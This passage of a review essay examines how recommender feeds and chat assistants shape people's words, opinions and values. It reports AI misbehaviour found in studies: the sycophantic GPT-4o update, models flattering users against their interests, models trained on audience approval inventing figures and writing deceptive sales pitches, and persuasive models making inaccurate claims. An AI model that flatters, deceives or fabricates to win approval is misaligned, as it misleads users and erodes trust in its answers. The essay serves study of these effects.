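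All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else goes on writing for the ranked feed, so they cannot show how authors would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. Authors might learn to write differently, and the effect on readers could be much larger than anything an experiment on individual users can detect.

### Would the same thing happen without ranking?

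Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Can We Fix Social Media?* that ranking is not the main problem. They simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini with a profile from a US election survey. Users could post about the news, repost and follow one another. About 92% of the resulting connections were between members of the same party. The top 10% of users had at least three-quarters of the followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users were slightly more popular, but partisanship explained only about 1% of the variation in followers or reposts.

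Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform had a crude recommender, although they describe these patterns as arising without one. Half of each ten-post timeline came from widely reposted posts by people the user didn't follow. A version that showed those posts in chronological order is a fairer test of the claim. In that version the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, so ranking had caused much of the inequality. But the parties remained just as separate, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger. They suggest that extreme posts stand out more when the posts around them are bland. In their account, people repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the network grows around provocative users even without a ranking formula.

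Another simulation did find an effect of recommendations. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, compared a network without recommendations to networks that suggested new connections or showed posts to additional users. Recommendations made opinions more spread out and more extreme, by up to 0.12 (the maximum score for spread was 1). But this recommender matched users by their connections and opinions rather than predicting engagement. The simulated users also couldn't repost anything, so the simulation left out the process that Larooij and Törnberg consider most important. The two results therefore don't really contradict each other.

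Neither result is strong evidence about people. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a cooperation game and described the players' personalities either in a paragraph or in a bullet list with the same meaning. The change in format lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but made a difference of only about one point for DeepSeek-V3.2. In their simulated social network, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten made users interact more with those who shared their opinions.

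Simulated users also often drift towards consensus where real users would go on arguing, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes. Larooij and Törnberg's own review of such simulations, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), calls insufficient validation a key weakness of the field. Some simulations match human behaviour better. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), adding verified news to the feeds of simulated users raised their engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study of people. Moving news to the top of the feed raised engagement even more. This supports using simulations to study reach, but a simulated user who changes a stated opinion has not adopted a value as a person would.

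The simulations are most useful as a warning against treating a chronological feed as a neutral baseline. Its posts still come through a network that people built by following whoever provoked or pleased them, so provocative values would keep some of their advantage even if platforms stopped ranking posts.

### More reach, less adoption

In terms of reach, the answer is yes for political posts on X, and probably yes for values more broadly, at least among Democrats. Both audits compared the ranked feed with posts from accounts that the same users had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the result. The result may not hold for other platforms. According to a 2021 report, TikTok's recommender predicted how long people would watch a video as well as whether they would like or comment on it. People may watch to the end because a video fascinates or appals them, or leave it playing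 without paying attention, and ranking by viewing time could favour quite different values from the ones that attract replies.

The evidence on adoption is weaker. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed changed some people's opinions about prosecutors and a foreign war, but such opinions are far easier to change than party loyalty. No experiment discussed here measured people's basic values before and after a change of feed. A single study could combine Epstein and colleagues' survey with Gauthier and colleagues' random assignment, ideally running long enough to distinguish a change of values from a change of opinion.

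Whether the extra reach goes to less beneficial values depends on what "beneficial" means. If it means what people would endorse on reflection, and their survey answers are a rough guide to that, the covariance between reach and benefit looks negative for Democrats on X and close to zero for Republicans. There is no comparable estimate for wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in wellbeing after seven weeks, but they measured the effect of the whole feed, much of which was jokes and football, rather than the effect of any value it spread.

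## Do chat assistants change what people say and value?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to a chat assistant every week. Unlike a recommender system, an assistant answers in its own words. Researchers have measured assistants' effects on people's vocabulary well, on their opinions fairly well, and on their values hardly at all.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used the word "delve" far more than people did. The word soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but that showed little about people's own vocabulary, since authors could paste in the chatbot's text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines podcasts instead, because people can't paste text into a live conversation. The latest version of the analysis covers 737,083 hours of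 speech from 824,634 episodes, after a classifier removed the scripted ones.

They first had GPT models polish human texts and scored each word by how much more common it became. They then estimated how often podcasters would have used each word without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control. This is a combination of other words, which the models neither favoured nor avoided, whose combined use closely matched that word's use before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the gap between the word's actual use and its synthetic control. The table shows this gap for "delve".

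| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise was clearest in science and technology podcasts, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was clear for only 13. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed popular. "Delve" probably declined because people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models also used it less. People may also drop a value if they come to associate it with chatbots, but a value is much harder to trace to a chatbot than an unusual word is.

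Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People copy one another's words to a similar extent. But a chatbot tends to use the same words in millions of conversations at once, so those words can also reach people who have never used it.

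### Writing that sounds more alike

Much published text now comes partly from language models. *Technohybridism* cites estimates that they helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late that year.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. The writing usually became more uniform in complexity, with variance falling by 21% to 50%. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts' grammar and the variance appeared to rise. By an automated measure, the texts kept nearly all their meaning, but such measures can miss a great deal. Abdulhai and colleagues' example of a grammar correction that reversed a student's reason might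 well have scored highly on one.

Sourati and colleagues also analysed more than 770,000 stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts published from 2018 onwards. In all three collections, writing complexity became less varied after ChatGPT's release. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, but the trend became nearly three times as steep. Changes in the amount of AI-written text predicted later changes in variety for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles, where there were too few months of data for a reliable test.

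These results don't show that people have changed how they write. Someone who lets a model polish every email may still write as before without it, and the texts that Sourati and colleagues collected include some that models wrote almost entirely. The podcasts are better evidence of a change in people, but that evidence covers only the use of individual words.

Rewriting also pulls texts in particular directions. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess authors' characteristics from their writing. Rewriting removed about two-fifths of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing for political party, and made the texts look more like the work of Democrats. It also made authors seem older, less empathetic and more concerned with morality. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), a model's suggestions made Indian participants'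 writing more Western in style. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes how readers can then get the wrong idea of what a writer thinks. If many people polish their writing this way, they may misjudge what others value, and anyone with a conformist bias may then copy a majority that doesn't exist.

### Opinions that come with the suggestions

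A writing assistant can also affect what its user thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had no assistant, and the others had one based on GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. As people typed, it suggested how to continue, and they could accept or ignore its suggestions.

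People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side in any given sentence. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they weren't just accepting its suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. The assistants had small effects on opinion, shifting it by 0.22 standard deviations in the favourable direction and 0.19 in the critical one. Even among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

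In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar effect in two further experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Opinions shifted even among people who didn't accept the suggested text, and warnings about bias made little difference.

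Persuasive arguments may not be the main cause, because in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment the assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence, and arguments would presumably have taken time to win them over. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that people who write with an assistant spend less time searching their memories for ideas and more time judging and developing the ones it presents. A teacher writing about exams who would have thought of a former pupil may instead consider a suggested sentence about fairness and never remember the pupil.

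These assistants were more one-sided than a company would normally make them, and the researchers measured opinions within the same session. But an assistant can influence people without being told to take sides. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions.

### How long persuasion lasts

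The largest experiments tested deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence helped much more. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

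Models can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The likely reason is speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

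The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. If accuracy matters as little in arguments about values, a persuasive model will help spread whichever values its operator chooses, and the covariance between spread and benefit will depend on who the operators are.

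But most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not planned this follow-up, but it is the longest yet for persuasion by chatbots. In another experiment, a model raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. When participants had a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect.

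In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month. If people kept losing 60% of the remaining effect each month, only 1% would be left after five months. In the later experiments, about 14% remained after a typical gap of ten months. Although the models and issues differed, this suggests that opinions slip back quickly at first but a small part of the change lasts. A shift of two points matters little after one conversation, but it could add up if people heard the same slant every week, though nobody has tested this.

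### Do values move too?

Few studies have measured people's values after they talk with a chatbot, and none of those discussed here tracked those values over months of ordinary use. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing lasting change. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of these scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and chatted about other things during four control scenarios.

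| Scenarios | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Control (the same 47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the control one, so they may not have noticed its influence. But the design allows another explanation for the change in ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The control average might not show this drift, because it was close to the middle and changes in the high and low ratings could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation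 out.

Even if the effect is real, "moral values" is a strong description of what changed. Participants re-rated the same scenarios they had discussed, and their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers didn't change consistently. The study didn't test whether the changes carried over to new scenarios. For example, someone who has become more tolerant of favouritism in general should also be more forgiving of a mayor who gives a contract to a cousin.

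*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured values more broadly, using Schwartz's list, which Epstein and colleagues also used to study X. Brief conversations with each of three commercial models led people to prioritize openness to change and self-enhancement more, and tradition, security and concern for others less. The conversations weren't meant to persuade anyone. The shift disappeared by the next task, and people's values didn't become detectably more alike. Participants did, however, reuse the models' words and ideas when writing their own advice.

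A temporary shift in values could still matter if it happens while someone is making a decision. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to take a job abroad or stay near her sick father. If she cares a little more about her ambitions for half an hour, and accepts the job during that time, she will live with the result long after her values return to normal.

X's recommender gave extra reach to posts about security and tradition and less reach to posts about achievement and power, roughly the opposite of what these chatbots did. But the recommender and the chatbots both seem to have put less weight on caring for other people. This may be a coincidence, since one study measured the values in a feed and the other measured the values people reported. It would be worth checking, because a pressure shared by several kinds of AI would be harder for people to escape.

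### Do people copy assistants as they copy experts?

Prestige bias might make assistants more influential, since they write fluently and seem to know about everything. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, only 15% of the people whose views the assistant opposed said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

Yet a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries found that they generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones (*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, 2026). They still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules. In related work, people were particularly wary of AI advice based on utilitarian reasoning, which recommends whatever does the most good overall (University of Kent, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*).

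*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, reports that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found both equally persuasive on everyday dilemmas. The AI's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons could make it less persuasive. People seem to check that the advice isn't ridiculous and then often accept it, which would let many bad values through.

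*AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which people often preferred a model's answers about moral dilemmas to human ones, and found them more virtuous and trustworthy. This result may differ from those of the other studies because these participants judged answers, while the others judged advisers.

On non-moral questions, people often defer to AI, but far from always. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They believed the AI had been trained for the task, and when it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time.

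Prestige doesn't explain the largest persuasion effects well. Hackenburg and colleagues never told participants whether they were talking to a person or a model, so the models' advantage over debaters can't have come from a label, although some participants surely guessed. Most people in the picture-guessing game didn't notice the word they were copying. Assistants therefore seem able to influence people without being especially respected. None of these experiments tested whether someone who relies on an assistant for good code or tax advice becomes more willing to adopt its views about how to live, which is the part of prestige bias that matters most for values.

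### When the machine is right

Chatbots can also help people abandon false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. The model answered the evidence each person gave, and belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. The effect was still there two months later, whereas the effects of political persuasion usually fade much faster. It may have lasted because someone who learns why a piece of evidence is wrong can't easily go back to relying on it.

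But the same technique can have the opposite effect, as Costello and colleagues reported in a 2026 paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. So talking with a model doesn't reliably improve people's beliefs, and the effect depends a lot on what the developer or operator has asked the model to do.

There is less evidence that assistants moderate political views. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Such conversations would bring the two sides closer if everyone talked to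 a chatbot that disagreed with them, but people choose their assistants, and many will prefer one that agrees with them. Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users of a model wrote more neutral essays, but the essays were about money and happiness, and a neutral essay doesn't show that its writer holds moderate opinions.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that people can keep something valuable after learning it from a machine. In this experiment with 30 populations, described earlier, 1,155 people moved through networks in which each step gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. People dislike losses, so only one of the 15 human-only populations found this strategy. All 15 populations that started with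 machines learned it, and nine still used it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Many players could explain the strategy in writing, so they weren't just imitating moves.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an earlier experiment, from 2022, that turned out differently. People copied a machine's better solutions, but later learners didn't adopt them. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that for a machine's discovery to last, it must be hard to find and easy to learn, and people must also be able to see that it works. Being able to see this mattered a lot in the later experiment, where learners saw each possible teacher's average score and 90% of those who could choose a machine did so. In a simulation where learners chose their teachers at random, machines no longer helped the best strategy to last.

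People seldom have a score for how good a value is, but they can tell how popular an idea is or how good an assistant makes them feel. If they judge values by these instead, the process that preserved the best strategy in the experiment could preserve a merely appealing value just as well.

### Separating AI from everything else

People's values were changing before chatbots arrived, and wars, prices, migration and television will go on changing them. So if a survey finds people more individualistic in 2030 than in 2022, that alone will be weak evidence of AI's influence.

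Yakura and colleagues dealt with this problem unusually well because their subject was convenient. "Delve" is unrelated to AI as a topic, unlike "prompt", which became more common because people had a new thing to talk about. It was also unrelated to the news, unlike "vaccine", which surged and faded with the pandemic. When the researchers repeated their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no comparable rise, so it is unlikely that ChatGPT had merely picked up words that were already becoming fashionable. They were also lucky that a single model with distinctive habits dominated the market for about 18 months.

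Researchers have none of these advantages when they study changes in values. If a model encourages people to put themselves first, its influence is hard to separate from that of advertisers, therapists and pop songs, which do the same. People now use many different models, which change every few months. Comparing heavy users with people who avoid chatbots doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups probably had different values to begin with.

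*Technohybridism* proposes separating four stages: a model generates an expression, people select it, they adopt it in their own practice, and it persists. Each stage needs its own evidence. The randomized experiments on writing assistants cover the early stages, and the podcasts show uptake and persistence for a few words. To test for effects on values, researchers would need to give a random group of people access to an assistant, wait several months, and then ask about subjects the users had never discussed with it.

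Even that could mislead, because people talk to one another. Suppose access to an assistant shifts users' answers by six points, and their friends without access shift by two points after hearing the users' new views. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of only four points, and it would understate the effect more for more contagious values. Researchers could reduce the problem by assigning access to whole schools or towns instead of individuals, as they do when testing vaccines that also protect recipients' neighbours.

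## What happens when AI models and generated media compete for approval?

People influence the AI systems that influence them, mostly by approving of some outputs and ignoring others. In training, developers have a model write several answers to a question, score them partly by how much people like such answers, and adjust the model to write more like the highest-scoring ones. People also go back to the assistants they enjoy using, and companies learn from whatever made a rival popular. Anyone with a message to spread can have a model write a hundred versions of it, test them on an audience, and publish the one that does best.

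None of these processes measures benefit, so whether they favour good values or bad ones depends on how closely people's approval matches what benefits them. People sometimes approve of answers that do them no good.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a real product involved sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

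OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

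An invented example shows how giving user approval more weight can favor flattery. A user announces a plan to quit work and sell candles. A cautious answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the cautious answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever approval has more than a third of the weight, even though the approval ratings may be useful for most other questions.

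OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision. Since the training had rewarded approval, a trial that measured approval was unlikely to show that the model had become too sycophantic.

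Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and add a trial phase for volunteers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret following flattering advice, but less so when they never find out that the advice was bad.

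OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed. The new ratings signal is therefore a likely cause of the problem, but the company hasn't shown that it was the main one.

### How much do people prefer flattery?

Training AI models on people's choices would reliably produce flattery if people strongly preferred it, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a small preference for agreeable answers across three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between two AI answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. The gap was similar in a collection from Anthropic, but only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. Much of the preference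 was harmless because it appeared when the user was right.

The results for mistaken claims about morality and relationships are more worrying, and they are the most relevant to values. Here the gap grew to 23 points in Chatbot Arena but was 3 points in Anthropic's collection, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Training on one group's votes could therefore make a model more likely to support a bad moral claim, while training on another's could make it less likely. The three collections also differ in their questions and instructions, not only their raters, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

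Even a weak preference could have a large effect if training applied it repeatedly. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and each round of training multiplies the ratio of flattering answers to other answers by 55/45. After ten rounds, 65% would be flattering. Real training includes other signals that counteract such a preference, so weakening one of them can matter a lot.

Sycophancy can also increase without users voting for it. Developers often have one language model grade another's answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values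 had effects in both directions. Showing the model a profile of the user just before the question led to a larger increase, averaging 7 points across 14 models.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that people like flattery that may be bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, they found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Even when Reddit users agreed that the person asking about a quarrel was in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

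In one experiment from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than the other group. They still trusted it more and rated its answers about 9% more highly. Fortune (2026) reports that 13% more participants were likely to use the sycophantic AI again.

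Nobody independently judged who was at fault in those real conflicts, and some participants may have owed no apology. But the effects also appeared in experiments with made-up dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person to be wrong. The covariance between approval and benefit looks negative at least in that setting, especially counting the benefit to the other person in the conflict.

A newer study suggests that the preference has a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave different instructions to versions of GPT-5.4-mini and had 200 people each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one version. The table shows how people rated each version on five-point scales, relative to the version told to put accuracy first. It also shows how often each version answered factual questions correctly in a separate test where a simulated user kept arguing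 for a wrong answer.

| Version of the assistant | Correct after repeated pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 82% | Reference | Reference |
| No added instruction | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Told to be supportive | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Told to agree and validate | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the default version better than the accurate one, but extra sycophancy didn't increase approval further. If that holds for other models and longer periods, competition for users would discourage companies from making their assistants much more accurate under pressure, but wouldn't push them towards total agreement. The study detected no disadvantage to participants from using the accurate version. In a second experiment, people used the AI's feedback to improve their own emails, and the final quality was about the same for all four versions.

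People may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, report that a model can become much more receptive (engaging with the user's view) without becoming more deferential. They also made human-written answers more receptive without changing the conclusions, and standard methods then classified those answers as more sycophantic. Researchers may therefore be measuring some courtesy as flattery. If users want courtesy rather than flattery, an honest assistant could compete by being courteous.

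### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), named after some writers' term for competition that leaves everyone worse off, tests what happens when a developer trains a model directly on an audience's reactions. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

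The audience was another language model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor. Each character compared two versions of a message, explained what it thought and picked one.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce text like that. The other method, text feedback, did the same but also trained the model to predict what each character had said about the two versions. In symbols, text feedback minimises

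L = −log P(winning version | source) − λ Σ log P(comment | source, both versions)

averaged over the training examples. The sum runs over the 20 characters' comments, and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, controls how much predicting them counts. Without the second term, this is rejection fine-tuning. The comments tell the model which parts of a message worked, whereas a vote only tells it which message won.

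The paper's summary reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. The gains measure how far above 50% the trained model's share of choices rose against the version from before training, so a 7.5% boost means it won 57.5% of the contests, not that it got 7.5% more likes. The increases in disinformation and deceptive marketing are relative to low starting rates, as the table shows.

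| Task | Gain, in percentage points above 50% | Share of messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 7.5 (Qwen, text feedback) | Disinformation: 1.66% to 4.79% (Qwen, text feedback) |
| Sales | 6.3 (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | Misrepresentation: 2.28% to 2.60% (Llama, text feedback) |
| Elections | 4.9 (Llama, text feedback) | Disinformation: 5.70% to 6.97% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) |

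The 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from about 17 posts to 49, out of 1,024 test articles. Misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27. The sales and election claims also combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales had only 5.7% more misrepresentation, while the run that gained 4.9 points in elections had 26.2% more disinformation.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any message containing a number that wasn't in the source. One post about a bombing in Quetta gave 80 deaths when the article reported at least 78. This method would miss false claims that don't involve numbers, and it would flag a true figure if it wasn't in the source.

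Training didn't always increase disinformation. Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age and income, populist language and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation did not. On social media, all four models trained with text feedback, two for each kind of audience, started with disinformation in 1.7% to 7.8% of posts and ended with it in 4.8% to 5.7%. The audience's comments may have pulled the models towards a particular style with a certain number of invented figures, rather than rewarding ever more invention.

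The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have been a useful control, because retraining a model on its own writing might change its honesty regardless of what the audience preferred. The same problem arose in Nettle's simulation of songs, where styles became simpler whether or not listeners selected for simplicity.

### What real audiences reward

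El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time (520 of 925 choices), close to the 55.9% in simulation. So the simulation predicted people's choices well, at least for electronics.

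But deception can't explain much of that advantage. Training increased the share of misleading pitches by only about a third of a percentage point, far less than the gain in appeal, so most of the improvement must have come from better writing. In this case, dishonesty looks like an occasional side effect of learning to sell.

Neither the simulated shoppers nor the human participants received a product, so they couldn't find out that a claim was false, such as that a watch case is silicone, and penalise the seller. Real customers can return products and write bad reviews, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabricated information. Such penalties are probably weaker for campaign speeches, since voters rarely see what would have happened under the other candidate. El and Zou didn't test the speeches or the social media posts on people.

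Human and AI salespeople can also mislead without lying. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examined chat models that recommended books, some of them sponsored. When instructed to persuade, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, and attached fewer caveats to the sponsored ones. Fabrication was only 3 points more common, so a check for false statements would miss most of this slant. Without that instruction, the models described sponsored and other books in much the same way.

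Language models also misjudge what people like. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared 1.17 million answers on three online platforms with what models wrote when aiming for more engagement. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Real engagement was more closely associated with emotional and expressive writing, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. A model relying on its own idea of what is popular may therefore include more reasoning than readers would reward. Training on real clicks could remove that difference between what the model writes and what readers reward.

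This finding also makes "Moloch's Bargain" harder to interpret. If the simulated readers shared other models' preference for evidence, they may have rewarded posts for including figures, some of which were invented. With human readers, the model might have learned to exaggerate feelings instead.

AI-generated text can already compete well with human writing. In the same study, a method for correcting the models' taste produced answers that people preferred to matching human-written ones 67.4% of the time, although they more often recognised the human-written ones as human. The study tested only one kind of writing, and people compared texts side by side, which they rarely do in a feed.

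The share of generated material in what people see online is harder to estimate, because the figures mentioned earlier cover only particular kinds of text, such as biomedical abstracts. A count of generated items would also be a poor measure of their influence, since views depend on how a platform ranks posts by engagement. Half the posts on a platform could be generated and get hardly any views, or a few generated posts could get most of them.

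Cheap generation also lets people choose from many more drafts. If appeal follows a bell curve, the more appealing of two drafts is on average 0.56 standard deviations more appealing than a typical draft, and the most appealing of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations more appealing. Suppose appeal and accuracy have a barely noticeable correlation of −0.1. The draft chosen from two would then be on average 0.06 standard deviations less accurate than a typical one, and the draft chosen from 100 would be 0.25 less accurate. If the correlation were +0.1, choosing the most appealing draft would improve accuracy by the same amounts.

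### When a test score stands in for the true value

Developers choose models by their test scores as well as by approval. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied what happens when those scores differ from what matters. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a test score and a separate true value, the good or harm it does in the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

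Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores above zero but has a negative true value, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In the simplest version, scores and values follow bell curves centred on zero with a correlation of ρ, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

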